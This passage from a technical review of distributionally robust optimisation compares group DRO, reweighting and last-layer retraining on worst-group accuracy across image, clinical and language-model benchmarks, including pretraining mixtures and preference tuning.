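Tuning for the average typically led to a weaker penalty and longer training, which gave the models more opportunity to memorise the rare examples.

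Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern across their four datasets. Without group labels in the validation set, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points (group subsampling) to 24.4 points (class subsampling). Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM tuned with validation labels reached 73.5%, so labels helped more in model selection than in training. Anyone who has training labels can avoid this drop by setting some of them aside for validation.

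The validation set can be quite small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images and 76.0% with about 60. But 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land at the validation set's proportions, and would include only one or two at the training set's, so the result doesn't mean that 119 randomly chosen cases are enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled validation data should use it to fit part of the model as well as to tune hyperparameters. The Waterbirds results support this. With the same 1,199 labels, Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy and last-layer retraining reached 92.9%.

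### Wrong, coarse and missing groups

Human annotation errors cause the same problem as errors in inferred groups. If annotators recorded the wrong background for 5% of the Waterbirds training images, the group labelled "waterbird on land" would have 106 images, about half of them actually on water. Subsampling every labelled group to 106 images would appear to balance the data, but about 75% of the birds would still be on their usual background, compared with 50% in a balanced set. Even a low error rate in a large group can fill a small group with mislabelled examples, so annotators should recheck the examples they assign to the rarest groups.

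Labels can also be accurate but too coarse. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained group DRO with four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities. They then tested it on 16 overlapping groups that distinguished the identities. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 69.9%, much better than ERM's 57.4% but almost the same as the 69.3% of Just Train Twice, which used no group labels in training. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gave results comparable to group DRO's, so the coarse identity labels may have added very little.

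Finer groups are not always better, because each group has fewer examples, which makes the estimate of its loss less reliable. Including irrelevant attributes also moderately reduced performance in the CelebA experiment with 64 groups.

Leaving out the attribute that matters is worse. Suppose a hospital groups patients with fluid around the lung by sex, and 20% of each sex have no chest tube. If the model misclassifies 40% of patients without a tube and 2% of the others, its error rate is 9.6% for both men and women. Because the two error rates are equal, group DRO would not give more weight to patients without tubes. A method based on high losses might still find these patients, but choosing its settings by worst-sex accuracy does little to favor settings that find them. Liu and colleagues leave open how well such methods work when the validation groups are wrong or missing.

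### Choosing a method with 0, 500 or 50,000 labels

Someone with no group labels should start with a strong pretrained model and class reweighting. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, this approach averaged 63.1% worst-group accuracy when tuned without group labels, compared with 57.9% for ERM and 54.4% for Just Train Twice. CVaR training and Just Train Twice are risky without group labels because they can't be tuned directly for the worst group. The next step is to read the model's mistakes on held-out cases, correct any wrong labels, and look for a shared attribute that could define a group. Even a few hundred group labels are likely to help more than another method that doesn't use them.

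With 500 labels, last-layer retraining is the best starting point, but it matters which cases are labelled. A random 500 of the Waterbirds training images would include only about six waterbirds on land. If existing records show the attribute, as a hospital's records of chest tubes might, they can be used to find similar numbers of cases from each group. Otherwise, a first model's mistakes are a good place to look for the rare groups. In Just Train Twice, the error set of about 257 images contained 49 waterbirds on land, compared with about three expected in a random sample of that size. The labelled set also needs cases that the model gets right, or the new last layer will overcorrect.

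With four groups, 500 labels allow 125 per group. Using 75 of these for fitting and tuning leaves 50 for testing, so a group accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about five percentage points. If retraining barely improves the worst group, the features may be inadequate, and a better pretrained network is worth trying before a more complicated objective.

With 50,000 labels, it makes sense to hold out about a fifth and compare subsampling with last-layer retraining. Group DRO is worth the extra tuning if subsampling would discard a lot of useful data to remove a shortcut that affects few cases, as on MultiNLI. The validation set must also be large enough to detect the improvement. At CelebA's proportions, 10,000 held-out images include about 85 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of almost four points. Group DRO beat subsampling on CelebA by only 1.3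 points, too small a difference to detect reliably with that validation set.

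## What the benchmark comparisons show

Most of the results so far come from Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, which researchers use because ordinary training does badly on some groups in them. Yang and colleagues tested the same methods more widely with SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark that covers 20 training algorithms and 12 image, text and medical datasets. They trained more than 10,000 models for it. The results predate current systems, so they serve as a baseline for later work.

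They tested the algorithms with group labels for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, and for neither. For each algorithm they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the best on the validation data, and repeated that run with three random seeds. Their main results are for the setting with no group labels, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. In that setting, methods that normally use groups use classes instead, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst class.

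### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues write the probability of a label as a product of three factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{p(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot p(y)$$

Three factors determine how strongly the training data favour a label: the evidence from the object itself, such as the bird's shape, what the attribute adds, and how common the label is. The evidence from the object is assumed to stay the same between training and use. If a bird's shape fits both types equally well and the background is land, the Waterbirds training frequencies favour "landbird" by about 62 to 1. A factor of 19 comes from the background, because 95% of landbirds but only 5% of waterbirds appear on land, and a factor of 3.3 comes from landbirds being more common. Balancing the classes removes only the factor of 3.3,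 so the odds would still favour "landbird" by 19 to 1.

Each dataset can contain several kinds of shift, and Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by the dominant one. They then split the network into the layers that compute features and the final classifier, and balanced the training data for one part or the other. The last two columns give the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points:

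| Kind of shift | Difference between training and test data | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label only in training | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | Some attribute values never occur in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

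The gains from balancing the classifier fit the earlier finding that ERM often learns useful features but weights them badly. Balancing the classifier does not help with attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues argue that the features themselves need to improve in that case, although balancing the features produces a small gain of 1.1 points. When an attribute value never occurs in training, there are no examples of it to give more weight to.

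### Results without group labels

The worst-group accuracies for five of the methods were:

| Dataset | ERM | Class reweighting | Group DRO on classes | CVaR training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 60.2% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 59.3% | 61.5% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
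| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| NICO++ (60 classes of image) | 35.0% | 25.0% | 31.1% | 27.8% | 38.0% |
| Living17 (17 classes of image) | 27.7% | 27.7% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.0% | 67.4% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 50.2% | 75.8% |
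| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 61.4% | 59.2% | 50.2% | 60.8% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| Mean | 59.9% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

The means depend heavily on a few datasets. Group DRO leads ERM by 4.6 points across all 12 datasets, but by only 2.0 points without CheXpert. Last-layer retraining has the highest mean, but its gains come from Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets it averages 0.6 points below ERM. CVaR training has a lower mean than ERM mainly because it loses 18 points on MultiNLI and 15 on MIMICNotes.

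Last-layer retraining reached 89% on Waterbirds, which is surprisingly high for a method with no group labels. It probably did well because it normally uses held-out data, and the Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds. Drawing equal numbers from each class therefore also balances the backgrounds. A similar method that retrains the classifier on class-balanced training data reached only 76.3%. A hospital whose validation data are as skewed as its training data is unlikely to match the 89% result.

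The table also doesn't show how well group DRO performs with proper groups. Yang and colleagues found that group labels in training greatly improved the performance of methods designed to use them, such as group DRO, but not that of ERM or Just Train Twice.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy can undo most of the benefit of a robust method. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tested alternatives that don't need group labels. On six datasets, they compared rules for when to stop training with an oracle that always stopped at the highest worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest average accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's, while stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class left it only 1.8 points below. The gap was 2.7 points for balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the class accuracies.

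The difference was largest on CheXpert, at 30.9 points against 0.4. If one label is rare, a model can raise its average accuracy by choosing the common label more often. The extra mistakes fall on the rare class, which usually contains the worst group, and they lower worst-class accuracy. On MetaShift, where the classes are better balanced, the two rules differed by less than half a point.

Worst-class accuracy can still hide a high error rate in a small group within a class. Suppose a validation set has the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, where 5% of waterbirds are on land. A model that misclassifies 40% of these and 2% of the other waterbirds has a class accuracy of 96.1%. A model that misclassifies 5% of both has 95.0%, so the worst-class rule would select the first model. CelebA, where men make up about 6% of blond people in the training set, had the largest drop under this rule,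 at 5.0 points.

Worst-class accuracy is therefore a sensible default for anyone without group labels, and it needs only the class labels that training already requires. But the 1.8 points is an average over six datasets, and it is little reassurance about a group that nobody has identified.

### Why worst-group accuracy can rise while precision falls

When each group combines a label and an attribute, a group's accuracy does not count cases from other groups that the model wrongly assigns that group's label. Precision does, because it is the share of cases assigned a label that actually have it. Across their models, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision rather than the average.

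For example, suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that the model has the same error rates for men and women. With a strict threshold for a positive result, it detects 300 of the 500 and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 healthy patients. With a looser threshold, it detects 425 and wrongly flags 1,425:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients with the disease | 60% | 85% |
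| Accuracy on healthy patients | 99% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Precision of a positive result | 76% | 23% |
| Average accuracy | 97% | 85% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 25 points, but more than three quarters of the patients the model now flags are healthy. That may be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is surgery. The model ranks the patients in the same order at both thresholds, so it is no better at telling the sick from the healthy.

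Yang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off. The example shows why it is unavoidable when the ranking of patients is fixed, but a better model could improve both figures. A comparison should therefore report precision alongside worst-group accuracy, and check whether changing the threshold would have achieved the same result.

### Evidence from clinical data

The four clinical datasets in SubpopBench give mixed results. On CheXpert, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 33 points, but class reweighting raised it by 32. Class reweighting did slightly better than group DRO on CXRMultisite and MIMICNotes. On MIMIC-CXR, the best of the 17 methods beat ERM by just 0.1 points. These results support correcting class imbalance in clinical models, but they provide little evidence for a worst-case objective in particular.

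Studies that define groups by patient characteristics are less favourable to DRO. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2022), Pfohl and colleagues compared DRO with standard training for predicting deaths in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days from hospital records. With few exceptions, no approach did better than standard training on the whole dataset for every patient group examined. They suggest that further improvement may require more data or less noisy data.

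Zong, Yang and Hospedales reached a similar conclusion about medical images in *MEDFAIR* (2022). The bias-reduction methods they tested were not significantly fairer than ERM, although the rule for choosing the final model could make a considerable difference.

Different definitions of a group help explain why CheXpert looks so different. SubpopBench defines a group by a label and an attribute, such as women with a disease. Pfohl et al. and Zong et al. define groups only by patient characteristics such as sex, so each group includes both sick and healthy people. In the example above, moving to the loose threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 85% if the groups combine disease and sex, but lowers it from 97% to 85% if the groups are just men and women. A method that mainly reduces errors in one class by adding errors in another can therefore look very effective under one definition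 and harmful under the other.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with much less data than most earlier studies used. For four of their five image datasets, they kept 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They made two versions of each, one with a single minority group and one with two. The spurious attributes included a watermark on photographs of faces and the colouring of tissue slides from two hospitals. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has about 1,500 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is spuriously correlated with their maturity.

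For each version, they trained one ResNet18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to repair it. They tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network for reacting to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's answer, asks a teacher whether the correct answer has also changed, and trains the network on the images where it hasn't.

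The following figures are averages calculated over the nine versions. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy but still misclassified over half of the worst group. Delzer and Bender applied it to finished ERM networks, which put it at a disadvantage because most of them already fitted every training image. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images to keep the data the same for every method.

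CFKD's lead also calls for some caution. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The study gives no error bars and started from a single network for each version.

With only two validation images in a minority group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the mean across four groups by 12.5. On one version of the watermark dataset, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true labels. With labels inferred from the network's explanations, it reached 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images placed in one of the minority groups belonged there. Less accurate labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement, so it probably reflects chance in model selection.

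On Follicles, the smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight, and the methods' results were much closer together. Last-layer retraining reached 70.8% on the worst group, group DRO and CFKD both reached 66.7%, and ERM reached 48.1%. The test set has only about 150 images, so the four-point difference could come from a single image. But the result suggests the ranking in the table may not hold once there are a few dozen examples per group.

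### When the minority group itself changes

Jo and colleagues tested whether their hierarchical version of group DRO, which allows for shifts within groups, copes better when the rarest group changes. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over three seeds, were:

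| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Hierarchical DRO performs about as well as group DRO on the original datasets. It does better under the shifts it was designed for, especially on CelebA, where it leads by 12 points and loses only about one point of average accuracy. Even so, its worst-group accuracy falls by 18 points when the men wear glasses.

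In a third test, Jo and colleagues rotated the minority group's images of handwritten digits by 90 degrees. Hierarchical DRO reached 71.8% and group DRO 65.9%, but group DRO's results had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across seeds, so three runs provide little evidence about the difference.

To set the radius without using the shifted test data, they ordered each group's training images along a line by the network's features and cut the line into fifths. They held out the top and bottom fifths in turn and chose the radius with the best minority-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, this split separated long-beaked birds from short-beaked ones. The procedure can only imitate variation present in the training data, so it couldn't have simulated the glasses directly. A single Wasserstein ball around the whole training distribution did much worse on both datasets at every radius they tried, which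 supports treating the groups separately.

The original Waterbirds figures are lower than the shifted ones because Jo and colleagues corrected three mislabelled species when they built the shifted dataset. With the same corrections to the original data, hierarchical DRO reached 95.1% and group DRO reached 94.1%. The corrections raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, which is more than the difference between many competing methods on this dataset.

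### A separate classifier for each group

Group DRO uses one final classifier for all groups. In 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed giving each group its own classifier, or expert, on top of shared features. If $R_{i,j}$ is the risk of expert $i$ on group $j$, the objective is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \Big].$$

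The first term trains each expert to do well on its own group, and the second penalises the worst of the 16 pairings between the four experts and four groups. The second term matters because each group on Waterbirds contains only one type of bird, so an expert could score perfectly on its own group by always giving the same answer. The group of a new case is unknown, so by default the system averages the experts' scores.

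Jeong and colleagues report the following means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.9% (0.1) | 39.2% (2.1) | 95.5% (1.5) | 23.5% (3.8) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (0.3) | 85.7% (2.2) | 96.1% (1.3) | 84.1% (2.4) |
| Multi-expert DRO | 92.2% (0.8) | 89.4% (1.2) | 94.2% (1.8) | 86.3% (1.9) |

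The new method improves on group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points on CelebA and 2.2 points on Waterbirds, while average accuracy falls by 1.5 and 1.9 points, respectively. If the runs are independent, the worst-group gain is about 3.3 standard errors on CelebA and 1.6 on Waterbirds. The evidence for an improvement is therefore reasonable on CelebA and weak on Waterbirds.

### Larger pretrained models

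Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections consistently and significantly improved worst-group accuracy. Supervised pretraining mostly did better than self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. Changing the architecture had less consistent effects. Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers were clearly better on images, and the basic version of BERT was already competitive on text. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with a large pretrained network. Together, these results suggest that better pretraining reduces errors on the worst group.

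It is less clear whether increasing model size also reduces the advantage of robust training over ERM. Testing this would require training several sizes of model with both objectives and the same tuning. The recent Waterbirds and CelebA experiments don't settle the question, because Jo and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues both used ResNet50, while Delzer and Bender used the smaller ResNet18 without pretraining. The gains in these tables may not carry over to a much stronger model, so it is worth measuring that model's worst-group accuracy under ERM first.

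### Reading a claimed gain

The apparent gain from a robust objective depends on the ERM baseline. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 23.5% in Jeong and colleagues' experiments, 62.6% in Jo and colleagues' comparison, 69.1% in SubpopBench and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' study. The 23.5% is probably due to a strong penalty on large weights, which Jeong and colleagues adopted from the original group DRO experiments, where it also lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy using labelled validation data. Multi-expert DRO's 86.3% is 63 points above the lowest of these baselines and less than one point above the highest.

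A fair comparison gives ERM the same validation labels, number of trials and stopping rule as the new method, and includes last-layer retraining if those labels identify the groups. If no group labels are available, only results from models chosen without them are relevant.

Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much results vary between runs, but it doesn't account for the small number of test cases. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 89% on that group has a standard error of 2.3 points. Every run uses the same 180 photographs, so averaging more runs doesn't reduce this error. Hierarchical DRO's lead of 1.1 points over group DRO on the original CelebA corresponds to two photographs.

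The uncertainty is even greater when a test uses only part of a small group. Jo and colleagues' shifted CelebA test includes only blond men with glasses, who are rare in the dataset. If there were 100 of them and the two results were independent, the 12-point lead would be a little under twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, but calculating by how much requires knowing how many cases each model gets right that the other gets wrong.

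On CelebA, multi-expert DRO classifies about seven more of the 180 blond men correctly than group DRO does, if blond men are the worst group for both methods. The 1.5-point fall in average accuracy means about 300 more mistakes on the 19,962 test images. Someone who cares mainly about the small group may accept that trade-off, but readers would miss it if only worst-group accuracy were reported.

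## Worst-case objectives in language-model training

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and its pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Group DRO is easy to apply here because it needs only a loss and a set of groups. The groups can be text sources, countries whose people answered a survey, or maths problems of similar difficulty. Comparing losses between groups is harder, because some text is much less predictable however good the model is.

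### Rare topics in the training text

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews mixed with varying amounts of news, then tested them on other reviews. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Adding nine news sentences for every review sentence raised the perplexity to 43.

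CVaR over individual sentences performed much worse, with perplexities above 80, because the sentences with the highest losses can be garbled text that no real test set resembles. Oren and colleagues therefore automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and took the worst case over mixtures of topics instead. Their *topic CVaR* can multiply each topic's share of the training text by at most the usual $1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ a topic with 10% of the text can make up at most half of the worst-case mixture.

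Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training data contained no news, however, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points compared with ordinary training.

### Why excess loss replaces raw loss

News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews. When Oren and colleagues ran topic CVaR on the raw loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news and the model did poorly on reviews. They corrected this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, which makes the objective a form of minimax regret. They got the estimate from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

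Suppose the two sources are contracts and chat messages. The table shows a model's loss per token on each source and the group weights after one group DRO update, starting from equal weights with a step size of 1.

| | Contracts | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Lowest achievable loss | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Excess loss | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| New weight, using raw loss | 0.25 | 0.75 |
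| New weight, using excess loss | 0.71 | 0.29 |

With the raw loss, three quarters of the weight goes to chat messages, where the model can improve by only 0.1. Using the excess loss instead shifts the weight to contracts, where the model can improve more.

In practice, the lowest achievable loss has to be estimated with a reference model, which may be poor. If the reference model was trained on few contracts and has a loss of 1.9 on them, the measured excess is only 0.1, the same as for chat messages. The model being trained then appears to have little left to learn from contracts.

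### Choosing a pretraining mix with DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text from each source should go into the training data of a larger model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the source weights over the whole run.
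3. Draw a new dataset according to those average weights and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

If $R_i(\theta)$ is the average loss per token on source $i$, the objective in the second step is

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \big[ R_i(\theta) - R_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big].$$

The update rule needs a non-negative loss, so Xie and colleagues replace negative differences on individual tokens with zero. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.7 lower on another, this changes the average excess from −0.1 to +0.25.

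The experiments used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large model of 8 billion. The method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of full medical papers from 11% to 0.5%. Compared with The Pile's default mix, the new mix raised average accuracy on five language tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The large model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, and training the two small models added only 8% to the computation.

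The loss also fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share DoReMi had cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, so more of the training data should come from text in between, which also helps with the other sources. If so, the default mix was inefficient, and improving the worst source didn't require raising the loss on any other.

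The chosen weights depend on the size of the small models. The losses of the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Parameters in each small model | Highest loss on any source | Average loss across sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mix) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Every version beat the default mix, but the billion-parameter proxy gave the largest weight increase to a different collection of web pages and led to a worse large model than the 280-million-parameter proxy did. The improvement over the default therefore looks more reliable than any particular set of weights.

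DoReMi's measured gain also depends on the baseline. The Pile's developers had chosen its default weights by judgement. On the GLaM dataset, which has eight sources, Xie and colleagues instead compared DoReMi with equal weights, and the first round gave no clear improvement in accuracy. They then trained a new reference model on the first round's mix and repeated the procedure. This raised the share of conversations from 10% to 22% and cut that of forums from 16% to 4%. Accuracy then matched that of a fixed mix tuned directly on the test tasks, although DoReMi had not used those tasks.

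### Groups of people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the one they preferred. If most of the comparisons come from one group, minimising the average loss favours that group's preferences.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of the worst group instead. Let $\pi(y \mid x, g)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the prompt also names group $g$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before preference training. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, define

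$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, g)}.$$

This is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D_g}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big],$$

where $D_g$ holds the group's comparisons, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Before training, $h_\pi$ is zero everywhere, so every group starts with the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. That makes the groups easier to compare than raw next-token losses do, although a group whose members disagree among themselves will still have a higher unavoidable loss.

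In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using a squared-error version of the loss. The groups were respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. The researchers treated the most popular answer in a country as preferred and another answer, picked at random, as rejected, which discards disagreement within the country. Over five runs, the robust objective gave lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the average objective, and it narrowed the gap between countries. The evidence for any one country is weak, however. Egypt had 570 examples, and only a tenth were used for testing, so an accuracy of 70% there would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

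Because each prompt names the country, the model can give different answers for different groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study the harder case in which one set of responses has to serve everyone. They train a separate reward model to score responses for each group, then tune the language model to maximise the average reward of the group where it is lowest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

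The method also infers the groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refitting each reward model on its own annotators, and repeating. With two groups, it sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated the annotators from written descriptions of their preferences, and real people would probably be harder to separate.

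Choosing the lowest reward requires rewards that are comparable across groups. A reward model of this kind predicts choices from the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in one group fits that group's comparisons equally well. But the added constant would make the group look better off than the others, and training could then ignore it. Measuring each group's reward relative to the original model's responses would remove the constant, much as excess loss does in pretraining.

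Chakraborty and colleagues tuned Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three pairs of groups. They compared MaxMin-RLHF with single reward models trained on unbalanced and balanced data. GPT-4 judged how often each tuned model's responses beat the original model's. The last two columns are averages calculated over the three pairs:

| Training | Worst group, pair 1 | Worst group, pair 2 | Worst group, pair 3 | Average, worst group | Average, all groups |
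|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% | 52.8% | 54.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 56.9% |

Balancing the data accounts for 7.4 of the 10.5 points that the worst group gained. The other 3.1 points may be due to chance, since each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points. They could also come from having two reward models instead of one. Training on the average of the two rewards would show how much taking the minimum contributes.

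### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

Groups can also change during training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort maths problems into ten bins by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves.

They start from group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method that is also abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to Ramesh and colleagues' method. The model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the problem's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. With one correct answer in four, the correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts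 with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all four attempts fail, every score is zero.

A worst-case objective that put all its weight on problems the model never solves would teach it nothing about solving them, because a score of zero multiplied by a large weight is still zero. In Panaganti and colleagues' runs, the weight concentrated on the seventh to ninth of the ten bins, not on either extreme.

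Panaganti and colleagues raise a bin's weight when its average training loss is high, but the bin with the highest loss need not be the one where the model fails most often. By their formulas, the loss depends on standardised scores, which add up to zero for every problem. Just after sampling, a problem with one correct answer in four therefore has the same average loss as one with three in four, apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Other differences appear only as the model changes during the update.

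Their second method keeps the weights equal but varies the number of attempts per problem, with an average of four. By their analysis, the number of attempts should be proportional to the square root of a bin's variance to reduce noise in the updates. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, their problems should get two and six attempts respectively. This lowers the average variance by 20% compared with four attempts per problem in both bins.

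They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on about 14,000 problems. The figures show the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Model size | Standard training | Reweighted bins | Varied number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

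Averaged over problems, both methods improve on standard training by five to seven points. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates more. The evidence about worst groups comes from a smaller study on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO and 39.6% with Panaganti and colleagues' version.

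The method that varies the number of attempts maximises an average over the problems at their actual frequencies, yet it does about as well as the method that reweights bins. The gains may therefore come mostly from directing effort to informative problems, which doesn't require a worst-case objective.

### Could fixed weights do the same?

Ramesh and colleagues tested this most directly, in simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the robust objective, and equally well in one set-up. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect, while the robust objective lowered the worst-group loss. In some of the simulations, however, the squared-error version of the robust objective lowered the worst-group loss but led to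 worse responses for that group than ordinary training did.

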